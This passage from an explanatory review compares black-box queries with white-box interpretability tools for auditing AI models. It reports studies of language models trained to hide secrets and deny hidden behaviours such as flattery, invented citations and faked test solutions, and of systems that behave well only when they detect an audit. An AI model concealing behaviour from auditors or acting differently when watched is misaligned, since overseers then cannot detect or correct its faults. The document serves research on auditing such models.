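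Black-box methods had a more serious weakness with one of the malware detectors. They learn from altered copies of an input that change the detector's answer, but removing features from a harmless app almost never made the detector label it malicious. For most of the apps, these methods therefore had too little to learn from and could return an empty explanation.

The deletion test uses only inputs and outputs, so it shows that integrated gradients and LRP were better at identifying features that affect the output, but not whether they matched the network's internal steps. Warnecke and colleagues also got fairly similar explanations without the original weights by training copies of two of the networks on the originals' outputs and running LRP on the copies. On average, about 70 percent of the top ten features matched those from the original for one network, and about 55 percent for the other.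 This requires a very large number of queries, but withholding the weights doesn't entirely prevent outsiders from using white-box methods.

### Changing a concept inside the model

An auditor with internal access can also change the activations and see what happens. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used this to test language models for bias. They first found a direction v in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender. They then replaced the activations h with

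h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1 and ρ measures how far the input already points in that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the gender signal that the input carried, and adding λv puts back a chosen amount, with λ between −1 and 1. The bias score is the slope of the line that best fits the output as λ changes. If the predicted conviction rate is 40 percent at λ = −1, 50 percent at 0 and 60 percent at 1, the slope is 10 points.

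In one experiment, a legal language model called Saul-7B had to decide whether to convict a defendant based only on a transcript of something the defendant had said. Changing the transcript from White Mainstream English to African American Language raised the conviction rate by less than 3 points. Steering the model's activations along a direction for race gave a slope of about 20 points.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because a slope and a difference between two groups are different measurements. The slope for Saul-7B also fell below 5 points when the researchers computed the race direction from a different set of texts. Another black-box test, which simply stated the defendant's race, found a gap of almost 15 points in the opposite direction, with more convictions for white defendants. Queries therefore revealed a large effect of race, but it depended on how the prompt conveyed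 race.

The experiment on credit scoring is more convincing. Stating an applicant's gender changed the chance that Llama-3.1-8B predicted bad credit by less than 1 point, but steering gave a slope of about 5 points, to the disadvantage of men. When first names replaced the explicit gender in the applications, the gap was 4.3 points for the most strongly gendered names. Steering had pointed to a real bias that the first queries missed and the queries with names confirmed. Steering also had almost no effect on how much the model relied on other facts, such as credit history, so the slope is less likely to have come from general disruption.

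### Whether internal access helps an investigator

Investigators often want to find what is wrong with a model, whether or not they can describe its computation. Researchers test this ability by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether an investigator can find it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model had to guess each secret using one tool at a time.

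When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best black-box tools, which vary how the prompt is presented, led the investigator to the right answer more than 90 percent of the time for the instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools, which showed the investigator words or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active inside the model, also helped in these two cases, but less. No tool of either kind worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret, which would leave little to find in its activations. When the model had to use its secret to answer ordinary questions, the white-box tools helped in most cases.

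In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily admitted to the behaviour, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. One method used only examples of suitable denials, while the other also used confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of discouraging confessions gave 56 models.

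The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. Seven of these tools were black-box and five were white-box. At the end of each investigation, the agent listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

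With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. Giving it new ways to vary its prompts made almost no difference. But three tools that used another language model to write a whole batch of varied prompts, and ran them together, raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
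|---|---|---|
| Documents | Denials only | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Conversations | Denials only | Almost none, at about 34 percent |
| Documents | Denials and confessions | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Denials and confessions | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Even in the first group, the white-box tools were far behind the best black-box tool, which succeeded 86.6 percent of the time. But that tool's advantage also depended on the training. On the models in the last row, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. So the overall figure of 58.0 percent is weak evidence of how the best tool would do on a model that is good at hiding something.

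Queries can fail almost completely to detect a sufficiently narrow behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

### Why useful evidence went unused

Surprisingly, extra information can make an investigator less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent didn't turn into a correct guess. For example, one model wrote code that merely reproduced the expected test answers when a problem was impossible. The SAE tool listed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which were a good clue, though one that is much easier to recognize when you already know the answer. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for faked solutions.

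Other tools distracted the agent. One steering tool was supposed to make models more honest, but it often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads and found the real behaviour only 22.3 percent of the time, well below its success rate with chat alone. Agents also neglected some useful tools. They never used one of the black-box tools in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The batch versions probably succeeded partly because they generated varied prompts for the agent.

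The comparison is somewhat unfair to internal access. The agent could give the batch tools a hint about what to look for. But three of the five white-box tools, including the SAEs and activation oracles, always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, so the agent could not use them to examine the model's activations on a topic it suspected. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model even in 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same readings.

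White-box tools sometimes helped. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two batch tools, so access to the internals wasn't necessary even for this model.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

All these results come from deliberately altered models, and the alteration can affect the comparison. Training on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic throughout a model's activations, even on unrelated text. In an earlier version of Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, these traces made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

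Planting a behaviour in a model can also make white-box tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training had damaged some models' general abilities in two published collections of altered models. The logit lens tended to reveal more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their abilities. Wang and colleagues then built 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. White-box tools helped an investigator find the racial bias, but one of them lowered the average score for age bias by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5.

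Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it, and used edited prompts to find its causes. In one case, when asked to explain a function that returns random numbers, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

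Another language model then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use activation oracles, SAE features or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. It is more convincing because Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the three co-authors helped develop the autoencoder.

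The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause only 0.6 percent of the time. A secret planted in a model stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. But when the cause is an ordinary phrase in the prompt, the investigator can already see it and needs to know whether it affected the behaviour.

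The test did not allow the predictor to edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would have given away the answer, so its results are not evidence against steering. Anyone with query access could also have answered the test's questions by running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues note that internal tools are most needed where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Poor results on questions with known answers suggest that the tools may also do poorly in those cases, but don't show that they do.

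### How easy it is to mislead an auditor

An AI system can behave differently in an audit than in practice. The models that researchers built to fool LIME and SHAP behaved well only when they detected artificial records. An auditor who submits realistic inputs is harder to fool, but a system could still recognize the auditor's account and change its behavior. Cen and Alur are therefore too optimistic when they say that employees can pretend to be fair in an audit of human decisions, but that query results are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice.

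White-box explanations have their own weaknesses. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that change an image slightly so that its heatmap shows whatever the attacker wants, while the network's answer stays the same. They gave all six methods in their comparison the lowest rating for resistance to manipulation. A network's owner can also tamper with its feature visualizations.

*AuditBench* gives only limited support for the idea that internal evidence is more reliable when a model is hiding something. The idea is plausible because a model can learn to deny a behaviour without removing it from its activations. But although the training against confession dealt only with what the models wrote, white-box tools stopped helping once that training became stricter. The evidence may have become fainter, or the agent may have been worse at interpreting it.

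Access to the internals gives an auditor more ways to catch deception, because a deceptive owner has to keep the outputs, activations and weights consistent with one another. It helps most when the auditor can choose the inputs and methods without telling the owner in advance. An auditor who receives only a finished heatmap has very little protection against deception.

### What auditors can see, and a fairer comparison

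Outsiders can download the weights of open models such as Llama and Gemma, which is why so many of these experiments use them. Cywiński and colleagues reported in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to the leading closed models before release. In 2026, researchers were still publishing proposals to expand that access. Developers also examine the internals of their own models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 to investigate questions such as whether the model was reasoning about its grader without saying so.

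Some auditors can't submit their own queries. Cen and Alur describe New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, which require auditors to calculate selection rates from past applications. Auditors may use invented applicants only when there are too few records for a meaningful result.

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their weights, but auditors may not need a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box methods remotely on the company's servers or work at a secure site, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. Remote access needs careful design, because an auditor who can request enough internal values may be able to reconstruct the weights.

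A direct test of whether access to the internals helps would randomly assign skilled investigators to work with queries alone or with queries and weights, for the same length of time. Those with weights could use the internal tools on any input. The models should include some with planted flaws, some with natural flaws already confirmed by editing inputs, and some without flaws, to count false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) meets some of these conditions. Its auditor, GPT-6 Astra, looks for planted flaws in medical models without being told which models have them. But it gets weights only for two networks without flaws, so that part of the study can show whether weights lead to false alarms, not whether they help find more flaws.

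To test how well explanations resist deception, a separate team could play the dishonest owner and try to hide a fault from each group. Testing how closely explanations match the computation requires networks whose internal steps are already known, such as pairs that produce the same outputs in different ways. If access to the weights helped investigators only on that last test, researchers would still have good reason to want it, but regulators would have much less reason to demand it.
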